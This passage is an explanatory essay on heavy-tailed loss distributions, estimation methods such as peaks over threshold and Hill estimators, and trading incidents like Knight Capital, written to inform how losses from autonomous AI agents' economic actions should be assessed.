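# Heavy-Tailed Losses from Autonomous Economic Actions and What They Imply for Deploying AI Agents

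## What it means for losses to be heavy-tailed

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of a loss exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Very large losses are then rare but still too likely to ignore. Insurers and bank regulators have long worked with such distributions, because a handful of events can account for much of what a firm loses over many years. The same concern arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with outside effects, such as making payments, placing orders or changing data, with little or no human approval of each step. Most of an agent's errors cost little, but if the tail is heavy, a few can cost as much as thousands of the others combined, and a spending limit or insurance premium based on typical errors may be badly wrong.

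Suppose a company has watched its agent make 1,000 purchases. Each lost only a little money, through a small overpayment or an unnecessary delivery fee. What can the company infer about losses from the next 100,000?

Part of the answer requires no knowledge of the distribution. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every purchase has the same chance of being the costliest. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978) illustrates this with the tenth observation, which is equally likely to hold any rank among the first ten and so sets a new record with probability 1/10. By the same symmetry, the costliest of all 101,000 purchases falls among the first 1,000 with a probability of about 1%. The company should therefore be 99% sure that an error worse than any so far will occur among the remaining 100,000. Wilks, in *Recurrence of extreme observations*, derived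 the general rule that after m observations, another 19m give a 95% chance of exceeding the largest, which here means 19,000 more purchases. The US standards agency NIST (1994) raised the same issue for engineers in the preface to a volume on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, noting that for many phenomena old records must be broken, so the worst past case is a poor basis for a design.

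The rule gives the chance of a new record loss, but not its size. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, whereas deployers add suppliers, raise budgets and swap models.

### Actions, losses and the unit of counting

The company in this example is the deployer, the person or organization that puts an agent to work and grants its permissions. Each purchase is an autonomous economic action, meaning an action with monetary consequences that a delegate takes without case-by-case approval. Employees and ordinary programs can also be delegates. Traders and order-routing software could lose a firm's money this way long before AI agents could.

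Severity is the size of a single loss, and frequency is how often losses occur in a given period. Either can change without the other. A better model may make half as many errors without changing the chance that any given error costs a million dollars. That chance can even rise if the model mostly eliminates low-cost errors.

Both numbers depend on whether losses are counted by action, episode or year. Suppose an agent misreads a currency field and overpays by $500 on each of 2,000 orders before anyone notices. An analyst who counts each action separately records 2,000 equal small losses and sees no tail. If the analyst instead counts episodes, each running from the first faulty action until someone stops the agent, the same error is one loss of $1 million. Annual totals combine that loss with the year's others. The episode is usually the better unit for questions about the tail, because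 the actions within it share a cause.

### Three tails compared

Write P(X > x) for the chance that a loss X exceeds the size x. Three distributions cover most of what follows.

- Exponential, with mean m: P(X > x) = e^(−x/m). Each further step of m in size divides the chance by about 2.7.
- Lognormal: the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with standard deviation σ.
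- Pareto: P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α for all x above a minimum x₀. Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by 10^α, wherever one starts.

A loss X has a power-law, or Pareto, tail if the probability P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Heavy tails are a broader class, defined by comparison with the exponential. A tail is heavy if the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−cx) is unbounded for every positive rate c. Both the lognormal and the Pareto meet this definition.

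In this comparison, all three distributions have a mean loss of $10,000. A Pareto distribution with minimum loss x₀ has mean αx₀/(α − 1), so with α = 1.5 the minimum loss is $3,333. The lognormal has σ = 1.5.

| Chance that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 4.4 | 1 in 5.2 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 164 |
| $1 million | e^(−100) | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
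| $10 million | e^(−1000) | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 164,000 |

Under the exponential distribution, the probability that an error causes a million-dollar loss is e^(−100), or about 1 in 10^43, so such a loss will practically never happen. Under the Pareto distribution, an agent that makes a few thousand errors a year would cause one every year or two on average.

Day-to-day experience would not reveal the danger to a deployer, because on most days the agent with Pareto losses looks cheaper than the one with exponential losses. Under the Pareto, 81% of losses stay below $10,000, against 63% under the exponential, and the median loss is about $5,300, against $6,900. The Pareto and the lognormal are also hard to tell apart except at very large losses. Losses above $100,000 are more likely under the lognormal, but losses above $10 million are about 140 times as likely under the Pareto. Distinguishing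 them in real data takes formal tests and a good number of large losses.

Another way to compare tails is by the share of the total cost that comes from the worst few cases. For a Pareto with α above 1, the costliest fraction p of losses accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of the total. Newman derives this in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The fraction of losses above a size x is (x/x₀)^(−α), those losses make up a fraction (x/x₀)^(1−α) of the total, and eliminating x gives the formula. With α = 1.5, the costliest 1% of losses make up about 22% of the total. For an exponential distribution, the share is p(1 + ln(1/p)), or about 6%. Newman's estimate for large American fortunes corresponds to α = 1.1, at which the richest 20% would hold about 86% of the wealth.

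The tail index also decides which averages exist. The average of X^k is finite only if k is smaller than α. A Pareto therefore has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less, and an infinite variance when α is 2 or less. All the moments of a lognormal are finite, although its tail is heavy. (Newman, like many physicists, quotes the exponent of the density, which is α plus 1.)

When the distribution of losses has an infinite mean, any real set of losses still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average is no reliable guide to the next set's. It can be small many times and must occasionally be huge. Infinite variance with a finite mean is a milder problem. With α = 1.5, the average converges as observations accumulate, but its typical error shrinks with the cube root of their number instead of the square root. To halve the error, the deployer needs eight times as much data instead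 of the usual four.

The deployer can use these formulas to estimate how large the next record loss is likely to be. Among 1,000 exponential losses with mean $10,000, the median value of the largest is about $73,000, and among 100,000 it is $119,000. For the Pareto, the figures are $426,000 and $9.2 million, because the largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The first 1,000 losses also leave out part of the average cost. Losses bigger than the typical 1,000-loss maximum contribute 0.6% of long-run cost under the exponential and 9% under the Pareto with α = 1.5. With α = 1.1 they contribute about half, so even an accurate log of 1,000 errors could miss half of what the agent costs.

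### High variance, skew and rare events of known size

Heavy tails and high variance are different properties, though people often use "heavy-tailed" loosely. Variance measures spread, and it can be large when the tail is light. If a trading desk's daily results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million, they vary widely, but the chance of a result $10 million below average is about 1 in 10^23. A lognormal with a small σ has a small variance and a tail that is heavy by definition, but the heaviness only shows at sizes too unlikely to occur in practice.

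A skewed distribution is not necessarily heavy-tailed. The exponential distribution, for example, is strongly skewed but light-tailed. Even a very broad distribution need not follow a power law. Newman lists several that span orders of magnitude without following one. The numbers of sightings of North American bird species appear to be lognormal, and wildfire areas may follow a power law only up to a cutoff.

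A rare loss of known size is not heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent controls a single contract worth $1 million and has a 0.8% chance each year of losing all of it. The deployer can budget for an expected loss of $8,000 a year and knows that the agent can't lose more than $1 million. Any hard upper bound on losses technically makes the tail light, but a bound helps only if it is below the losses that would seriously harm the deployer. If it is far above them, the deployer in practice faces a power law.

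### Value at risk and expected shortfall

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) distinguishes two standard measures that reduce a tail to one number. Value at risk at the 1% level is the smallest loss within the worst 1% of cases. Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss within that worst 1%. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, calls value at risk a measure of "the worst expected loss". That wording is easy to misread, because the worst losses are larger than value at risk.

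Value at risk and expected shortfall can rank two agents in opposite orders. At the 5% level, the exponential in the example above has a value at risk of about $30,000 and the Pareto only $24,600, so the Pareto looks safer. But the Pareto's expected shortfall is $73,700, compared with $40,000 for the exponential. Acerbi and Tasche object that value at risk does not measure how severe the losses beyond the threshold are. This hardly matters for an exponential, because expected shortfall exceeds value at risk by one mean loss at every level. For a Pareto, expected shortfall is a fixed multiple of value at risk, α/(α − 1), which is 3 when α = 1.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

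Adding up the value at risk of separate agents can also understate their joint risk. If two independent agents each have the 0.8% chance of losing $1 million, each has a value at risk of zero at the 1% level, since a loss is less likely than 1%. Together they have a 1.6% chance of at least one loss, so their joint value at risk is $1 million. A deployer who sums the separate figures would set aside nothing. Expected shortfall does not have this defect. It is $800,000 for each agent and about $1 million for the pair, so the separate figures sum to more than the joint one. In January 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) moved its market-risk rules from value at risk to expected shortfall to capture "tail risk".

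The better measure is harder to estimate. The natural method is to average the worst 1% of recorded losses, which means averaging only ten losses in a sample of 1,000. If α is 1 or below, the true value is infinite, and the estimate will not settle however many losses are recorded.

### One large loss instead of many moderate ones

When a total comes out far above expectations, there are two broad explanations: many losses ran somewhat high, or one loss was enormous. In a heavy-tailed series the second is usually right. Probabilists call this the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for n independent losses from the same distribution. For large x,

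P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(largest of them > x) ≈ n · P(X > x).

Under the Pareto, the chance that one of two losses exceeds $1 million by itself is about 1 in 2,600. The chance that both exceed $500,000 is about 1 in 3.4 million, because that requires two unlikely events. When the two losses total more than $1 million, one of them exceeds $1 million by itself about 98% of the time. Under the exponential, that figure is 2%, because every split of a given total is equally likely. For even lighter tails, such as the bell curve's, an even split is the most likely. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes this equal sharing as typical of light tails, but also shows that one loss can dominate outside the heavy-tailed class, so dominance alone does not prove a heavy tail.

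The difference between the Pareto and the exponential grows with the number of losses. Suppose a deployer budgets $10 million for 1,000 errors. Under the Pareto, the bill reaches $20 million about 0.6% of the time, nearly always because of one loss of around $10 million. Under the exponential, the chance of the same overrun is below 1 in 10^130, and errors in general would have to be about twice their usual size. In the Pareto case, a review that looks for a general decline in quality would usually miss the cause.

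The principle does not need a very small α. As Vezzani and colleagues point out, it holds for every positive α, including values above 2, where the variance is finite and ordinary totals follow the bell curve. It concerns rare, very large totals, which the bell curve does not describe. Nor does it need a power law. Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996), in *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, studied models of an insurer's accumulated losses and confirmed that these cross a high level as the result of one big jump, for Pareto, Weibull and lognormal claims alike. (The Weibull is another standard family, heavy-tailed for some parameter values.)

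The principle does not describe ordinary years. With α = 1.5 and 1,000 losses, the largest is typically about 4% of the total. For the largest loss to routinely match all the others combined, α has to be around 0.5.

The principle also fails if losses are too dependent on each other. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence it can tolerate. If two losses are always equal, for example, a large total consists of two large losses, not one. For deployers, the relevant case is correlated failure, in which many agents or firms fail at once from a shared cause. The total may then consist of thousands of similar losses, and the principle applies only if the analyst counts the whole episode as a single loss.

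### Where heavy tails come from

*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists many mechanisms that produce power laws, including control algorithms that tune themselves on past observations, and suggests that power laws are so common "because many roads lead to them". A heavy tail in a loss record therefore does not show which mechanism produced it. Four mechanisms are most relevant to delegated spending.

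One source of heavy tails is multiplied growth. When a loss is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is a sum of many terms, which tends toward a bell curve, so the loss is roughly lognormal. Growth that stops at a random moment gives a power law instead, by an argument that Newman credits to Reed and Hughes. Suppose a fault doubles the accumulated loss every hour, and each hour there is a one-in-two chance that someone catches it. The chance that it survives t hours is 2^(−t), and by then the loss has grown by a factor of 2^t. The chance that the loss exceeds x times its initial size is therefore about 1/x, which means a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. If the hourly chance of detection rises to three in four, the tail index becomes 2. In this model, faster monitoring changes the shape of the tail as well as the average loss.

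Cascades through networks can also produce heavy tails. Newman's basic example is a grid in which each square is occupied with probability p, and a fire that starts in one occupied square burns every square connected to it. Well below a critical value of p, about 0.593, clusters are small and fires stay local. At the critical value, cluster sizes follow a power law. Real systems have no obvious reason to be exactly at the critical value, but some models reach it without outside tuning. In one, trees fill the grid until a huge cluster forms, lightning burns it down, and the trees grow back. Newman notes that nobody considers this an accurate model of real forests.

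Careful design can have a similar result. In a model by Carlson and Doyle that Newman also describes, a forester places firebreaks to get the most timber, putting them close together where fires often start and far apart where they seldom do. The rare fires that start where the breaks are far apart can then spread further. Similarly, a deployer who puts most of the checks where errors are most common limits the losses from those errors but leaves more room for large losses from rare ones.

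Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that cyber losses might follow a power law because shared software and suppliers connect firms in networks. In insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, they found that events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.7 and 0.85. However, they measured size by a weighted count of victims, not in dollars.

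Finally, losses can be heavy-tailed because the exposures behind them are. If an agent forfeits 2% of a contract's value whenever it errs, its losses follow the distribution of contract sizes, scaled down by a factor of fifty and with the same α. Very unequal exposures are common, in part because things that grow in proportion to their current size become more unequal over time; Newman's figure for the populations of US cities corresponds to α = 1.3. When exposures produce the heavy tail, the largest loss can come from an ordinary mistake on the largest contract.

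## How a heavy tail is told from a merely wide one in data

So far α has been known. But a deployer has only a list of past losses and has to estimate α mostly from the few largest, because the many small ones contain little information about the shape of the tail.

### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

The standard method, called peaks over threshold, discards the small losses. The analyst picks a threshold u, keeps the losses above it and subtracts u from each. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, set out the theorem behind the method. As u rises, the excesses of most common distributions approach a single family, the generalized Pareto:

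P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential, and if it is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. A bell curve gives a ξ at or slightly below zero, however wide it is. The lognormal is harder to classify because its ξ is zero in the limit, but the fitted value is usually positive at the thresholds analysts use.

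The usual way to estimate a positive ξ is the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each large loss to the threshold. Losses of $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000 over a threshold of $10,000 have ratios of 2, 5 and 20. Their logarithms average 1.77, which is the estimate of ξ, so α = 1/ξ is about 0.57. Three losses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range for α runs from 1.2 to 1.8. Across that range, the chance that a loss above the threshold is more than 100 times the threshold varies from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 4,000.

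Even that range is valid only if the threshold u is right. If u is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing u and apply many of them to rainfall records from Padova. Several methods kept all 663 days above the lowest candidate threshold. Another kept 54, or only 20 when Belzile and Davison restricted the range it could search.

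A common visual check is to plot the average excess over a threshold against that threshold and look for where the plot becomes straight. The line is flat for an exponential and slopes upward for a power law. But Chen and Wang point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) that this check fails when the mean is infinite, because the true average excess is then infinite too.

The choice of method can determine whether the estimated mean is finite. *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007) studied one year of losses at six large banks. For one bank, a generalized Pareto fitted to all the recorded losses gave ξ = 1.28, which implies an infinite mean, while a Hill estimator corrected for small samples gave 0.82, which implies a finite one.

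### Why a straight line proves little

The probability that a Pareto variable exceeds x is a straight line with slope −α when plotted with both axes logarithmic. Many claims of power laws rest on such a line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) plots 100 values drawn from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots look roughly straight. A fairly straight line is therefore necessary for a power law but not sufficient, because other distributions can also look straight over the range that a small sample covers.

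The slope can also be badly wrong. Fitting a line to the logarithm of an ordinary histogram of 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 1.5 gave an α of 0.39, with a reported standard error of only 0.05. An analyst would have wrongly concluded that the mean was infinite. Maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the α that makes the observed data most probable, recovered 1.50. A line fitted to the cumulative plot also came close in this case.

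### The Clauset procedure

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure that many later studies of losses follow:

1. For each candidate threshold, fit a power law to the values above it by maximum likelihood. For continuous data this is the Hill estimator again.
2. Measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and the observed cumulative distributions. Keep the threshold with the smallest distance.
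3. Simulate a few thousand data sets from the fitted model and repeat the first two steps on each. The p-value is the fraction of simulated sets that fit worse than the real data. Reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less.
4. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under rivals such as the lognormal. If the difference is within the range of chance, the data favor neither.

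A high p-value here means only that the test did not reject the power law. With 100 or fewer observations, the test on average failed to reject it even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, and 17 passed. They found convincing support for the power law over all the rival distributions in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the test rejected the power law for that one too.

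Drees and colleagues, cited by Belzile and Davison, showed that the procedure tends to choose thresholds that are too high. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports that the procedure rejected simulated data with true power-law tails. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for the procedure, adds that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is insensitive to differences in the far tail, which is the part that matters most for losses.

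### A lognormal and a power law that fit the same losses

Suppose a firm records 300 losses above $10,000 in a year, drawn from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2 and a median of $85 has fewer than 1% of its losses above $10,000, but above that threshold it predicts losses similar to the Pareto's.

| Expected number of losses above | Pareto | Lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
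| $20,000 | 106 | 111 |
| $50,000 | 27 | 25 |
| $100,000 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| $450,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The differences are smaller than the chance variation in one year's counts. A likelihood comparison does little better. The log-likelihood favors the Pareto by 1.4 on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is 1.9, so most samples are inconclusive. The test would need about 1,500 losses above the threshold to find a significant difference even half the time, and more if the analyst could adjust the lognormal to fit.

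The largest of the 300 losses will typically be around $450,000. The Pareto model predicts a loss more than ten times that size, above $4.5 million, about once in 32 years, while the lognormal predicts one about once in 1,070 years. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes and meteor impacts, where forecasts from two fitted forms "can differ enormously" even when the data cannot distinguish between them.

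De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that both a Pareto and a lognormal described the largest real losses at six banks reasonably well, and a test that allowed for thin tails could not rule them out at any of the banks. They then simulated a million years of losses under each model. In a one-in-20 year, the median bank lost 0.066% of its assets under the Pareto and 0.047% under the lognormal. In a one-in-1,000 year, it lost 0.468% and 0.070%. For a bank with $100 billion in assets, that is $468 million against $70 million. This last gap shrank to 0.40% against 0.27% when they let the number of losses vary more from year to year.

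They considered the Pareto figure more plausible because it was closer to the capital banks already set aside for such losses. This is weak support, since those amounts came largely from the banks' own models. Clauset and colleagues suggest looking instead for a mechanism that favors one form. The doubling fault described earlier, for example, would favor a power law.

### How slowly the average settles

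When α is close to 1, even the average loss is hard to estimate. For example, a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1,000 has a true mean of $11,000. The second column shows the median sample average, so half of all samples of that size have a lower average. The figures come from the stable distribution that sums of such losses approach.

| Losses recorded | Median sample average |
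| --- | --- |
| 100 | $4,900 |
| 1,000 | $6,100 |
| 100,000 | $7,700 |
| 1,000,000 | $8,400 |

The firm would need about 15 billion losses to bring the median within 10% of the true mean. With α = 1.5, a thousand losses are enough to bring it within 5%.

The sample average is usually too low because most samples contain too few of the rare, huge losses. In large samples, the chance that the average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is 91% when α = 1.1. The remaining 9% of samples overshoot, some by a great deal, which makes the average over all possible samples correct but does not help a firm that has only one sample.

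Losses with an upper limit can behave the same way. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, simulated losses between 100 and 100 million with α = 0.8 and a true mean of 5,940. One sample of 1,000 losses averaged 3,516, about 60% of the true mean. Across 1,000 such samples, the mean of the sample averages was 5,882.

### Errors in the loss records

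These calculations assume a complete record of losses that all come from one distribution. Real records depart from this in at least four ways.

Most organizations record only losses above some minimum, which was €10,000 for the banks in the study by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues. For an exact power law, this floor does not change α, though it hides how many small losses there were and what they cost in total. The floor affects a lognormal fit more. A lognormal fitted to all the recorded losses implied an average loss of less than one dollar in several categories, probably because a lognormal with a very low median and a large σ can imitate a power law above the floor, as in the example above. Records can also have a ceiling. Henderson and colleagues note that insurance claims leave out losses below the deductible and amounts above the policy limit, which makes the largest losses look smaller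 than they were.

Public databases contain only the losses that someone found worth reporting. Suppose the true α is 1.5 and the chance of a report grows with the square root of the loss, so that a loss 100 times larger is ten times as likely to appear. The reported losses then have an α of 1.0, and a finite mean looks infinite. In general, if the chance of a report grows as x^b, the apparent tail index is α − b, up to the size at which nearly all losses are reported. Selection can also make a tail look lighter. In the discussion of the bank study, the economist Darrell Duffie observed that only surviving firms contribute to such databases, so losses big enough to destroy a firm are missing. It is somewhat reassuring that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated a ξ of 0.68 from the six banks' internal records, close to the figure of about 0.65 in their earlier study of publicly reported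 losses.

Pooling firms of very different size can create a heavy tail that no single firm has. If each firm's losses are exponential with a mean proportional to its size, and firm sizes follow a power law with α = 1.1, the pooled losses also have a tail index of 1.1. Analyzing firms separately avoids this but leaves less data for each estimate. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues did so, and their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. Andrew Kuritzkes, who commented on the study, calculated the capital that otherwise identical banks with 20 losses a year above $1 million would need for a one-in-1,000 year. It ranged from $208 million at the lowest ξ to $4.3 billion at the highest. The pooled estimate gave $935 million, more than four times what the first bank would need and about a fifth of what the second would. With one year of data, he could not tell whether the banks really differed or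 the estimates were just noisy.

Finally, conditions change over time. Henderson and colleagues cite a catalogue of cyber catastrophes in which 82% of the economic losses fell between 1998 and 2004. An analyst whose data began in 2005 would miss most of the damage, while one who included the earlier years would have to assume that they still apply to today's software. Large events also tend to cluster, and clustered events carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so early users of peaks over threshold kept only the largest observation in each cluster. Counting an agent's losses by episode serves a similar purpose.

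### The objection that no loss is infinite

Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, even though an infinite mean looks like a mathematical artifact, given that a firm cannot lose more than it has. They accept that the total amount of money in the world is finite, but warn that imposing a bound can give misleading results.

Cirillo and Taleb take the bound seriously and try to calculate with it. The difficulty is that data seldom reveal where it lies. In their simulation, the largest of 1,000 losses would typically be about 560,000, far below the limit of 100 million. An ordinary Pareto fitted to one such sample gave α = 0.81 and therefore an infinite mean. Their solution, the dual distribution, has three steps:

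1. Map each loss Y, which lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound H, to a new variable Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). Z has no upper limit.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto to the tail of Z, using the usual methods.
3. Map the fitted tail back to Y, and calculate the mean and the expected shortfall there.

The map barely changes losses far below H. For a bank worth $100 billion, with L near zero, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, one of $50 billion becomes $69 billion, one of $99 billion becomes $461 billion, and a loss of the full $100 billion becomes infinite. Because recorded losses barely change, Cirillo and Taleb could reuse published estimates for 89 banks. Some of those estimates implied infinite means.

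With H set at 100 billion, value at risk stayed almost the same as in the original study, but expected shortfall became finite. The original study had substituted median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond value at risk. For trading and sales at the 1% level, expected shortfall was almost nine times the median shortfall. In another business line, halving H changed value at risk by less than 0.01% but lowered expected shortfall by 13%. In the simulation, the method estimated the mean at 5,922, compared with a true value of 5,940, though it was given the correct H.

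The method replaces an infinite answer with a finite one, but it does not supply the missing data. With α = 0.8 and losses between 100 and a maximum H of 100 million, about 64% of the mean comes from losses above 1 million, which make up only 1 in 1,600. More than half of samples of 1,000 losses contain no loss that large. The estimate therefore depends on the fitted tail continuing far beyond the observed losses, and on a value of H that comes from outside the data. Raising H to 1 billion would increase the true mean by 62%. *Robust quantification of the exposure to operational risk*, the abstract of a talk on bank losses, proposes that an expert set the maximum single loss on economic grounds and that the regulator validate it.

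The bound also depends on whose losses count. Cirillo and Taleb consider only the bank's own losses and exclude any that spread to others. Suppose a firm worth $10 million runs an agent whose errors can cause up to $10 billion of harm, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1,000. If the firm pays for all the harm until its money runs out, each error costs it about $27,500 on average, while the average total harm per error is about $122,000. Using the firm's own value as H gives only the smaller figure. The larger one requires an estimate of the worst harm that customers, suppliers and strangers could suffer, which is not on the firm's balance sheet.

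## Losses from trading

Trading provides some of the best data on heavy tails because exchanges record every transaction, not only those that lost money. These records measure price changes, but a trader's profit or loss also depends on which positions the trader holds and how large they are. The loss from a mistyped order, a faulty program or an unauthorized trade depends above all on how large a position builds up before someone stops it. The tail of price changes, of trading profits and losses, or of losses from such incidents is therefore poor evidence for the tails of the other two.

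### Price changes

*Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (Gopikrishnan, Meyer and Stanley, 1998) analyzed every trade on three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995, measuring relative price changes for 1,000 companies over intervals of 5 to 120 minutes. Changes between 2 and 100 standard deviations followed a power law, with a tail index α of 3.1 ± 0.03 for gains and 2.84 ± 0.12 for losses. Researchers call this the inverse cubic law because α is close to 3.

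With α = 3, a price move twice as large is about eight times as rare. Under a bell curve, moves of 20 standard deviations would almost never happen. Still, this tail is milder than most of the loss tails discussed so far. Its variance is finite, and expected shortfall is only 1.5 times value at risk, compared with three times when α = 1.5. But the fourth moment is infinite, so estimates of the standard deviation converge slowly.

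Later studies found similar values elsewhere. In *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, Pan and Sinha estimated the tail index α at about 3 for Indian stock indices, over both one minute and one day. This agreement fits the principle of the single big jump. A day's price change is the sum of many one-minute changes. If those changes are independent, an extreme daily move usually comes from one extreme minute, so daily changes have the same tail index as one-minute changes. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) still uses the cubic law as the benchmark that a simulated market should reproduce.

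The exact shape of the tail is less certain than the number 3 suggests. *New statistic for financial return distributions* examines whether a power law or an exponential describes the tail better. The stated errors are probably also too small, because large price moves cluster in time.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Gabaix and colleagues attributed the law to very large orders. In their theory, the chance that a trade's volume exceeds V falls as V^(−3/2), and a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its volume. A price move larger than x therefore requires a volume larger than some multiple of x², and the chance of that falls as (x²)^(−3/2) = x^(−3).

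*On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations* disputes both premises. In London and New York, the average effect of a trade on the price grew much more slowly than the square root of its volume V. If it grew as V^0.3, for example, the theory would predict a tail index of 5. Volumes on London's electronic market did not have a power-law tail. In reply, *On the Origin of Power-Law Fluctuations in Stock Prices* argues that this evidence comes from small and moderate trades, whereas the theory concerns large ones, which traders usually split into pieces. The rival explanation is that prices jump when few people are offering to trade, whatever the size of the order. *Stock returns versus trading volume* (2013) judged that the two mechanisms may well coexist. If so, an agent could cause an extreme price move with an outsized order, or with an ordinary one when few people are offering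 to trade.

### How positions change the tail

Leverage means holding positions larger than one's own capital, usually by borrowing or by trading futures. An investor with leverage of 2 loses everything if the price falls by 50%, but with leverage of 10, a fall of 10% is enough. If α is 3, a fall of at least 10% is 125 times as likely as a fall of at least 50%. Leverage can therefore make ruin far more likely, but constant leverage does not change α, because it multiplies every loss by the same factor.

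The tail index of losses changes when position size varies. If position sizes have a tail index of 1.5 and are independent of price moves with a tail index of 3, the losses take the index of the heavier tail, 1.5. A trader who adds to losing positions does even worse, because the position is largest when the price has moved furthest against it.

Selling options also makes the tail heavier. The seller collects a premium and makes a small profit on most days, but must pay out if the price moves far enough. Many sellers offset small price moves by trading the underlying stock, which leaves them with a loss that grows roughly with the square of the move. The chance that this loss exceeds x is the chance that the price move exceeds a multiple of √x. With α = 3 for prices, that chance falls as x^(−3/2), so the losses have a tail index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. This holds only over a limited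 range, because the loss from very large moves grows in proportion to the move, not its square.

Forced liquidation feeds losses back into prices. When the price of an asset falls, lenders and exchanges sell the positions of borrowers who can no longer cover their losses, often automatically. Suppose each fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further fraction f of that fall. The total fall is then the original one multiplied by 1 + f + f² + …, or 1/(1 − f), so it doubles if f = 0.5 and grows tenfold if f = 0.9. The fraction depends on how much traders have borrowed and how many buyers remain, which few people know in advance. If f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the multiplier exceeds m with probability 1/m, which gives it a tail index of 1 and a much heavier tail than that of the original price moves. The process ends, however, when no borrowers are left to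 liquidate or the price reaches zero.

Trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, have the opposite profile. *Trend followers lose more often than they gain* derives the distribution of their results when price changes follow a bell curve. At one setting, 63.5% of trades lose money, but the average winning trade is larger than the average losing one. A trend follower with many losses may therefore be safer than an option seller with very few.

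Comparing traders with each other gives another distribution. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* (2014) reports a power law in a risk-reward measure across the users of an online platform, but its tail contains only winning traders, so it is of little use for estimating how much the worst trader can lose.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a fault in its order-routing program. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) traces the fault back nine years.

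In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg without it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

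When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so the fault worsened the prices Knight got.

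Knight's systems detected the problem before the market opened and sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

The loss averaged only about $115 per trade, so an analyst would see its size only by counting all the trades as one episode. The fault lost about $10 million per minute while it ran.

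On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million by mistake into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each describe the error in detail in a *Final Notice* (2024).

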